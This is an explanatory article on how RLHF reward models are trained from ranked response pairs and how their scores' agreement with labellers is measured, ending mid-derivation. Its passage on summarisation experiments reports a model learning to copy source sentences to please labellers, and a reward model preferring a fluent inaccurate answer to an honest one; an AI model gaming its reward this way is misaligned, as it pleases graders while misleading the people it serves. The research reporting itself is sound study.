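# Training reward models on ranked response pairs, and how well their scores agree with human labellers

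## What a reward model is and what it means to agree with labellers

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how good people find the response. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then ask people, called labellers, to compare responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses score higher. A labelled pair is the record of one comparison, and consists of two responses to the same prompt and a note of which one the labeller preferred.

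A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't necessarily make it useful. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this kind of training makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the less likely of two synonyms. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or good advice, but most people can tell the better of two, so reward models are trained on comparisons. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Labellers could instead give each response a mark out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments at OpenAI that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful on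 synthetic tasks.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and attach a small linear layer that turns the network's representation of the whole text into a single number. Most laboratories read that number through the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

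$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. If the responses score 3.2 and 2.2, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of being the labeller's choice. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, so the scale has no natural zero. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose a zero by shifting all scores so that answers written by labellers averaged 0.

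The score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, partly to keep it away from kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training. The other use, best-of-N sampling, involves generating several responses, scoring them all and keeping the top one, with no further training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) most often drew 16 responses when they used this method at Anthropic. Best-of-N sampling depends only on which response scores highest, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores, so the intended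 use affects which measure of agreement is worth having.

### What labellers record

The simplest task is to choose the best response, which Ziegler and colleagues had labellers do with sets of four. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses, because a ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 labelled pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries at a time and had them mark on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

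Some interfaces allow a tie. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the labeller has to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous language models, has also offered a tie option.

Most of this detail is lost before training. Bai and colleagues collected the strength of each preference, threw out comparisons at the weakest level, and treated the rest as equal. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". A labelled pair therefore looks the same whether the labeller thought the chosen response was brilliant or only less bad than the other, and both responses may be wrong. The form of the question can also change the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding that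 preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings.

Developers test a reward model by checking its scores against labelled pairs they set aside before training. The difficulty of this held-out test depends on what they hold out. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both training and test, and in a separate experiment they held out whole groups of labellers. When choosing between candidate reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only the test labels in which the labeller had expressed high confidence, and those pairs were presumably easier.

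### What a score can agree with

"Agrees with human labellers" can mean at least four things: that the scores match one labeller's choice, the majority choice of a panel, the researchers' own judgment, or the true quality of the response. Most held-out tests use one labeller's choice because most pairs get only one label.

The majority choice of a panel is more consistent than a single labeller's choice. If three labellers split two to one over a pair, a reward model that scores the majority's choice higher agrees with the panel's majority but disagrees with one of the three labellers. Stiennon and colleagues found that the most common choice of three labellers matched the researchers' judgment 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller's choice, but they usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

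Labellers and researchers can want different things, as they did in the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. The model's summaries were mostly sentences copied from the text, and a baseline that reproduced the first three sentences also beat the human summaries. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The language model had learned to please these labellers, but not to write what the researchers meant by a good summary. The labellers did have some reason to prefer copying, because the copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked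 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copied ones were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only on human-written summaries.

How well a reward model agrees with labellers depends as much on their instructions as on who they are. Bai and colleagues asked labellers to pick the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. A reward model they trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and the reverse was also true.

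In an example from the same paper, the researchers' reward models scored a fluent but inaccurate answer far above an honest one that the researchers considered better. The user had asked how US presidential elections work. The honest response admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search, while the fluent one got basic facts wrong, including the number of electors. The researchers wrote both responses, so the text was unlike the model-written responses in the training data, which may explain part of the failure. But the labellers were also not expected to check facts in any depth, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model can hardly learn to recognise errors from the choices of labellers who did not notice them.

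For mathematics and code, true quality can be checked independently. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests reward models separately on votes from Chatbot Arena and on problems with answers that a program can verify. The highest-scoring reward model on the votes, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with the voter in 66.6% of pairs. Its rate of choosing the correct answer over an incorrect one ranged from 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 79% on a set of mathematics problems. No such program exists for checking the quality of a poem or personal advice. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the responses if comparisons are the only evidence.

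### The measures and what they miss

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of held-out labelled pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which } r(\text{preferred}) > r(\text{rejected})}{\text{all held-out pairs}}$$

If the preferred response's score minus the other's is +2, +0.5, +0.1, −0.1 and −3 for five pairs, three of the differences are positive, so accuracy is 60%. Accuracy counts the errors at −0.1 and −3 equally, even though the second is much larger.

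One remedy, used in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), is to weight each pair by the difference in true quality between its two responses. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 10, 2 and 1. The pairs (10, 2), (10, 1) and (2, 1) then have weights of 8, 9 and 1. A model that gets only (2, 1) wrong has a plain accuracy of 67% and a weighted accuracy of 94%. If it gets only (10, 2) wrong, its plain accuracy is still 67%, but its weighted accuracy drops to 56%. This method requires the true qualities, which are missing from a file that records only one choice per pair.

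Accuracy also stays the same if every score is divided by a hundred, but the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning relies on, become a hundred times smaller. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when scores vary too little across a language model's responses, however accurate the reward model is. One of the six parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests gaps directly, using prompts with several right answers. For example, 3 and 7 are both right answers to a request for a prime number below ten. The reward model should score both above 8, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between 3 and 7.

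Measuring accuracy requires a rule for ties, and the choice of rule affects the result. Suppose that out of 100 pairs a model orders 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gives equal scores in 15. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as wrong, 71% if they are excluded, and 67.5% if each counts as half correct. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses the last rule, treating a tie as the expected result of a coin toss. Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimals, but an analyst can also count close scores as ties. *DualEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, does this when the gap between two responses' reward scores falls below a chosen threshold. Labellers can also judge two responses to be tied. Frick and colleagues leave those votes out, which removes the closest calls and probably raises every model's measured accuracy.

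The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on how many responses are compared. A random guess is right half the time with two responses and a quarter of the time with four. Most of *RewardBench 2* uses four, so a score of 60% is much further above chance there than on pairs.

**The agreement rate** applies the same idea to two people. It is the share of pairs on which two labellers, judging separately, choose the same response:

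$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{pairs on which both choose the same response}}{\text{all pairs that both judged}}$$

If two labellers judge 100 pairs, and both choose the left-hand response in 40 and the right-hand one in 30, they agree on 70%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. A high rate also doesn't prove good judgment, because two labellers who both reward copying will agree very often.

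**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the luck. With p₀ as the observed agreement rate and pₑ as the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeller picks each side,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the first labeller in the example chooses the left-hand response in 50 of the 100 pairs and the second chooses it in 60, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4.

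Correcting for chance makes studies with different formats comparable. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time in the earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues, where the task had four options, and 73% of the time in the later study by Stiennon and colleagues, where it had two. If chance agreement is 25% and 50% respectively, the kappas are 0.47 and 0.46, so agreement beyond chance was about the same.

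Kappa can change with the side on which responses appear, even when the labellers' judgments stay the same. Suppose the better response is always on the left. Both labellers choose it in 90 of 100 pairs, and in the other 10 one of them mistakenly chooses the worse response, five times each. They agree on 90% of pairs, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. If the sides are shuffled, chance agreement falls to about 50% and the same judgments give a kappa of about 0.8.

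**Kendall's tau** compares whole rankings. For k responses, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the reward model's scores rank them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, which is 83% here. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score 7,350 items from a website where visitors choose between things such as bike lanes and sliced bread. It found a mean tau of 0.55 between pairs of models, which means that two models put roughly 78% of item pairs in the same order on average.

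Tau counts every swap equally, so the order B, A, C, D also earns 0.67 against the labeller's ranking, even though best-of-N sampling would now return the wrong response. Tau also depends on what is being ranked. Frick and colleagues used reward scores to rank 20 language models and compared the result with a ranking from human votes. Athene-RM-70B was 66.6% accurate on single pairs, but its ranking reached a tau of 0.82, which means it put about 91% of the pairs of language models in the same order as the human votes. Each language model appears in some 1,600 comparisons, so individual mistakes largely cancel out. A reward model can therefore be good at ranking language models but mediocre at judging one response against another, which is what it has to do in training.

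**Calibration** is the match between predicted preference probabilities and the frequencies with which labellers make those choices. Bai and colleagues check it by grouping held-out pairs by score gap. Where the gap is about 1, labellers should have chosen the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and where it is about 2, 88% of the time. If they chose it in 90% of the pairs with a gap of 1, the model is underconfident. A common summary averages the mismatch over the groups:

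$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert a_b - p_b \rvert$$

where group b holds n_b of the n pairs, a_b is the share in which labellers chose the higher-scoring response, and p_b is the average probability that the model gave to that choice. With 100 pairs at a gap of 1 (90% observed, 73% predicted) and 100 at a gap of 2 (88% observed and predicted), the error is half of 17 points, or 8.5 points.

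Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the size of the gaps between scores. But a perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair, which is correct on average when the responses are in random order. Averaging within a group can also hide errors. Suppose the model predicts 75% for a group of pairs, where all labellers agree on half the pairs and the other half are toss-ups. The prediction matches the group's average but is wrong for every pair in it. A calibration test also covers only the kinds of responses it includes. Bai and colleagues trust their scores as probabilities within the range they tested, but report significant failures once reinforcement learning pushes towards much higher scores.

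## How the cross-entropy loss fits one score per response over all labelled pairs

Developers fit the model so that a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. They usually do this by minimising the pairwise cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all labelled pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for reward models trained on pairwise preferences.

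### From the Bradley-Terry model to the loss

Write σ for the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), and d for the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller's recorded choice has probability σ(d). If the choices are independent of each other, the probability of all n recorded choices is the product of n such terms. Maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights θ to make that product as large as possible. Taking the log turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and changing the sign and dividing by n gives the loss:

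$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. A model that scores every response the same gives each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The loss on a pair is 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points below.

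This is logistic regression on score differences. Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers h(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of that list, w·h(x, y). The difference between two scores is then w·(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)), so the features are the differences between the two lists, and the outcome is whether the labeller chose y₁. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must turn a probability of p into 1 − p. If training changes only w, the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Developers usually train the whole network, including h, and then this guarantee no longer holds.

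Most pairs get only one label, but the model can still learn probabilities because the same weights score every response. If the model were fitted to a single pair with one label, widening the gap between the two scores would always lower the loss, so no finite gap would be best. With shared weights, a change that widens one gap also moves thousands of others, which keeps the gaps moderate. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 pairs, and labellers chose one kind of response in 75 of them and the other kind in 25. The average loss over those pairs is lowest when the kind chosen more often scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher, which gives it a predicted probability of 75%. That loss is 0.56, the minimum for any model that treats the 100 pairs alike. A network can reduce it further by memorising individual pairs, but what it learns about them will be of no use on new responses.

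### Where the method came from

This statistical method is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo used maximum likelihood to rate players from tournament results in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units, so a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to deep neural networks. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly in small problems with features designed by hand. In the 2017 work, contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of Atari games and simulated robots, and chose the better clip. A network gave a reward to each moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips. About an hour of human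 feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Two groups applied the idea to text in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses and used a four-way version of the loss. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared two ways of fitting a reward to human judgments of summaries. One minimised the squared error between the reward and the judgment, and the other minimised a cross-entropy loss over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of a document's N summaries. Stiennon and colleagues then used the plain two-response loss for their summarisation work, and OpenAI later used the same all-pairs construction for InstructGPT.

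### Why wrongly ordered pairs pull hardest

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. For a single pair,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y^{+})} = -(1-\sigma(d)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y^{-})} = 1-\sigma(d)$$

Each pair therefore pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down with equal strength, 1 − σ(d). This is the probability the model gives to the choice the labeller did not make. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 higher, and about 0.95 when it scores 3 lower. One pair misordered by 3 therefore has about as much effect as 20 pairs correctly ordered by 3. The effect of a correctly ordered pair never reaches zero, so the gap between its scores can keep growing.

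The loss's gradients with respect to the two scores in a pair are equal and opposite, so they don't push the average of the scores up or down. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the labels contain no evidence about whether an answer about tax law deserves a higher score than a poem about the sea. If a model's scores are comparable across prompts, that must come from how the network generalises.

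The pull on a score also isn't the same thing as the change in the network. With the score equal to w·h, the gradient for the output weights w is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-\sigma(d))\,\big(h(x,y^{+})-h(x,y^{-})\big)$$

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out that if two responses have nearly the same representation inside the network, their contributions to the update almost cancel, so the pair produces only a weak update even when the model has the order wrong. For example, misranking a polite refusal and a harmful answer produces a large update because the two usually differ widely in style and meaning. A mistake of the same size on a correct solution to a mathematics problem and a copy with one wrong step may produce a small update, because their representations can be very close. The loss can therefore undertrain the model on the pairs that are hardest for it to distinguish.

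### The network and its zero point

The small linear layer that produces the score replaces the language model's layer for rating every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues left the rest of the architecture unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to write summaries and initialized the new layer with random weights.

The choice of starting model seems to matter little. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI started the final InstructGPT reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that it had further trained on public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from a model trained on labellers' written answers. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable and they needed far more compute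 in reinforcement learning.

The number of passes over the data mattered much more than the learning rate. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but after several passes the model had overfitted and did clearly worse on validation data. Ziegler and colleagues also stopped after one pass to avoid overfitting. Christiano and colleagues instead penalised large weights, tuning the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. They also averaged the scores of several networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons.

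The loss doesn't determine which score counts as zero, so developers choose a zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. OpenAI later did much the same for InstructGPT, using answers written by labellers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a stronger version in which the scores average 0 for each prompt. This removes differences in average score between prompts without changing the gaps between scores for the same prompt.

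Ziegler and colleagues also set the variance of the scores to 1, which keeps the reward on a stable scale as they retrain the model. But rescaling the scores changes the preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Dividing the scores by two, for example, reduces a gap of 1 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted preference from 73% to 62%. A calibration test therefore has to use the original scale or undo the division.

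### A ranking of four responses, worked through

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses a, b, c, d, from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.4. The ranking implies six labelled pairs:

| Labeller's preference | Score gap | Probability given to it | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −0.3 | 43% | 0.854 | 0.57 |
| a over c | 0.9 | 71% | 0.341 | 0.29 |
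| a over d | 1.6 | 83% | 0.184 | 0.17 |
| b over c | 1.2 | 77% | 0.263 | 0.23 |
| b over d | 1.9 | 87% | 0.139 | 0.13 |
| c over d | 0.7 | 67% | 0.403 | 0.33 |

The six losses add up to 2.185, a mean of about 0.364. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 83% and a Kendall's tau of 0.67. The one wrong pair accounts for 39% of the total loss, although its two scores differ by only 0.3.

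The sum of the pulls on each score determines which way it moves. Response a gets a total upward pull of 1.03 from its three pairs. Response b gets a downward pull of 0.57 from its pair with a and an upward pull of 0.36 from its pairs with c and d. The net pull on b is 0.21 downward, so its score falls slightly even though the labeller ranked it second. The net pulls on c and d are 0.19 and 0.63 downward. The four net pulls sum to zero, as they must when adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

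The example also shows that a model can have a lower loss than another while ordering fewer pairs correctly, because the loss rewards confidence that is justified on average. If the model swapped its scores for a and b, all six pairs would be in order, and the mean loss would be 0.314. If it kept the wrong order and doubled every score, accuracy would stay at 83%, but the loss would fall to 0.260 because the five correct pairs would lower it by more than the wrong pair would raise it. Tripling the original scores gives 0.243, and quadrupling them brings the loss back up to 0.260 as the penalty on the wrong pair grows.

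### Why InstructGPT kept each ranking together

To speed up labelling, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings, each of which yielded up to 36 pairs. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as one would with independent examples, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch element, so that the pairs contributed to a single update. The model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy and loss on validation data improved greatly.

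The statistical reason is that shuffling the pairs makes the network train on each response repeatedly. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across the training run, so the network updates its weights on the same text up to eight times in a single pass over the data. A model that overfits on its second pass will also overfit if the repeats come within the first. When all the pairs from a ranking are processed together, the network computes each score once, adds up the gradients from all the pairs that contain the response, and makes one update. In the worked example, that update would lower b's score slightly, whereas shuffled training would lower it in one step and raise it in two others.

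Correlation between the pairs makes the repetition worse. If a labeller overrates a response, perhaps because it opens with a joke they like, all eight pairs containing that response share the same error. Training on them in eight separate steps treats that one error as eight independent pieces of evidence.

Keeping the pairs from one prompt together saves computation, because most of the computation goes into running the network over the text. Nine responses then need only nine runs, since the same nine scores are used in all 36 subtractions. Processing the pairs separately would take 36 runs, even if each run handled both responses in a pair. An InstructGPT batch held 64 prompts, with up to 576 responses and 2,304 pairs.

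If every pair counted equally, a prompt with nine ranked responses would have six times the influence of a prompt with four. The InstructGPT loss divides by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2 for K responses, which gives each prompt equal weight if the division is done separately for each prompt.

### Pairs or the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the fact that one person produced them together. The main alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For the four responses above,

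$$P(a,b,c,d) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}+e^{r_d}} \times \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}+e^{r_d}} \times \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_d}}$$

With the example's scores, this is 0.338 × 0.689 × 0.668, or about 0.156, and its negative log is 1.86. With only two responses, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. Ziegler and colleagues' loss for choosing the best of four responses corresponds to only the first fraction.

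The six pairs are not independent under this model. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) equivalently describes the model as adding random noise to each response's score, drawn separately from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), and sorting the responses by their totals. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c therefore share the same noise in a's score. If all the true scores are equal, a beats b half the time and c half the time, but it beats both a third of the time, rather than the quarter expected if the comparisons were independent.

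The pairwise loss treats the six comparisons among four responses as independent, so it spreads probability over all 64 possible combinations of outcomes. Only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which a labeller who ranks the responses cannot produce.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the fact that comparisons with no response in common are independent under Plackett-Luce. A ranking of K responses contains at most K/2 such comparisons, rounded down, so a ranking of nine contains four. The paper adds that real people's comparisons are probably less independent than this, since someone ranking several copies of the same two items would be unlikely to make a fresh decision each time. A dataset of 36,000 pairs from 1,000 rankings therefore holds much less evidence than 36,000 pairs from separate tasks.

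When complete rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, scores fitted with the pairwise loss converge on the true scores as data accumulate, even though the pairs are dependent. An estimator with this property is called consistent. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability that response a ranks above response b is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever other responses are in the list. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) therefore treats the pairwise loss as a quasi-likelihood, which gets the probability of each pair right but ignores the dependence between pairs.

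Splitting rankings into pairs loses some precision compared with fitting each ranking as a whole. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge, and that the whole-ranking likelihood is more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the truth. The paper also simulates datasets of 10 to 500 rankings, with four or nine responses per ranking. Both methods improved with more data, but the whole-ranking method had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

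These results depend on assumptions that real reward models don't meet. Zhu and colleagues assume that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, so training adjusts only the last layer. Their simulated responses had three features each. For a network with billions of adjustable weights, how it handles repeated text may matter more than a small gain in statistical efficiency.

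Their guarantee also covers only the kinds of comparison that the data contain. They built an example with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring response gives a poor result on average, however many comparisons one collects. A response that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance, and choosing the highest score tends to select it. They analyse a pessimistic remedy, which lowers each response's score in proportion to its uncertainty. The penalty for drifting from the original language model has a similar effect during reinforcement learning.

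Partial rankings cause a more basic problem. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that extracting every available pair from a partial ordering and weighting the pairs equally is inconsistent, meaning that some error remains even with unlimited data. Suppose labellers see three responses and mark only the worst, where b and c are equally good and a beats each of them 75% of the time. Under Plackett-Luce, labellers will mark a as the worst 10% of the time, and b and c 45% each. If we count "a over c" whenever c is worst and "c over a" whenever a is worst, a wins 45 of every 55 comparisons with c, or 82% instead of 75%. The fitted score gap between them is then 1.50 instead of 1.10. The order is still right, but more labels of the same kind would never correct the gap. Marking only the best response doesn't cause this bias, because the other responses don't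 affect the relative chances of any two being chosen first.

The InstructGPT data were not complete rankings either. The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training, so the proof of consistency for complete rankings doesn't strictly apply to the remaining pairs. We don't know how much this affected the scores, but dropping ties would tend to make the remaining preferences look stronger than they were.

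### Ties, soft labels, margins and random answers

The standard loss treats every label as certain and equally strong. Most variants change that by replacing the labeller's choice with a number q between 0 and 1, the weight given to "the first response is better":

$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

where d is now the first response's score minus the second's. The pull on the first response is q − σ(d), which vanishes when the model's probability equals q. With q = 1, this is the standard loss.

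Ties can enter as half labels, with q = 0.5. If the model's scores are 2 apart, it predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and the tie pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.38. Dropping the tie removes this pull. Christiano and colleagues used half labels when people judged two clips equally good, but left out pairs that people said they could not compare. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) merges the two answers. It labels pairs of clips on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the person cannot judge between them. Training on that label pushes the scores together, although someone who cannot judge has given no evidence that the clips are equal.

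**Soft labels** use other values of q. If three out of four labellers prefer the first response, training with q = 0.75 stops widening the score gap at 1.10, whereas a single hard label would keep widening it. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained directly on the preference probabilities they had collected. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead uses estimates of how strong each preference is, and suggests that soft labels help with strong preferences by stopping the model from fitting them too quickly. Many projects discard the grades that could supply values of q, and according to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), some of their losses also ignore pairs of similar quality.

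**Margins** use the strength of a preference in a different way. They require a strongly preferred response to win by more:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(d-m)$$

where d is again the preferred score minus the rejected one, and m is larger for stronger preferences. A pair that is right by 1 has a pull of 0.27 under the standard loss, but 0.5 with a margin of 1. Meta used this loss for *Llama 2* (2023), setting the margin according to whether the labeller had called the chosen response significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin did so more strongly. Meta dropped the margin when it trained Llama 3, as Lambert notes.

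A margin changes what the score gap means. Suppose again that labellers choose one kind of response 75% of the time, and that every label carries a margin of 1. The loss is lowest at a gap of 1.78, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of 86%. The order is the same, so best-of-N sampling is unaffected, but the scores are no longer calibrated, and reinforcement learning uses larger score differences than the labels support.

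**An assumed rate of random answers** deals with carelessness. Under the standard model, the chance of a labeller choosing the worse response shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. People sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which makes the probability of the recorded choice

$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

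The prediction can never go above 95% or below 5%, so no single pair can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. The effect on the gradient is larger. When a label contradicts the model by a gap of 5, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99 under the standard loss and only 0.11 under the modified loss. The modified loss has its largest gradient, about 0.63, on pairs that the model gets wrong by about 1.5. A few careless labels therefore do much less damage to scores that many other labels support. The drawback is that the loss also discounts correct labels when the model is confidently wrong, since correct and careless labels look the same in the data.

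## What theory says about the order of the learned scores

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, every response has a real score, and the gap between two scores determines the preference probability p, the chance that a random labeller prefers the first response to the second. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the model that minimises the pairwise cross-entropy loss predicts the true p for every pair. Each p corresponds to exactly one gap, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the model also recovers all the gaps between responses to the same prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that the best possible scoring function is then the true reward. The learned scores can still differ from the true ones by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the order of the responses.

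### One comparison per response

Real training data are much too sparse to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which used 1.7 million votes to score 130 language models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models often have only N/2, because each response appears in just one pair. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons, whereas N log N is about 1.2 million. With no responses shared between pairs, separately estimated scores could not be used to compare responses from different pairs.

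A reward model avoids this problem because, as in any regression, it uses the same weights to score every response. It learns one function that turns embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each prompt and response) into scores, so it can also score responses no labeller has seen.

According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a fixed true score, and that a labeller adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, independently for every comparison. Independence is the most demanding assumption, because it rules out a group of labellers who all dislike the same kind of response.

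Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, they prove that the error of a neural network's predicted probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of labelled pairs n grows. Leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\text{error} \lesssim B\,L\,\log^2(n)\; n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

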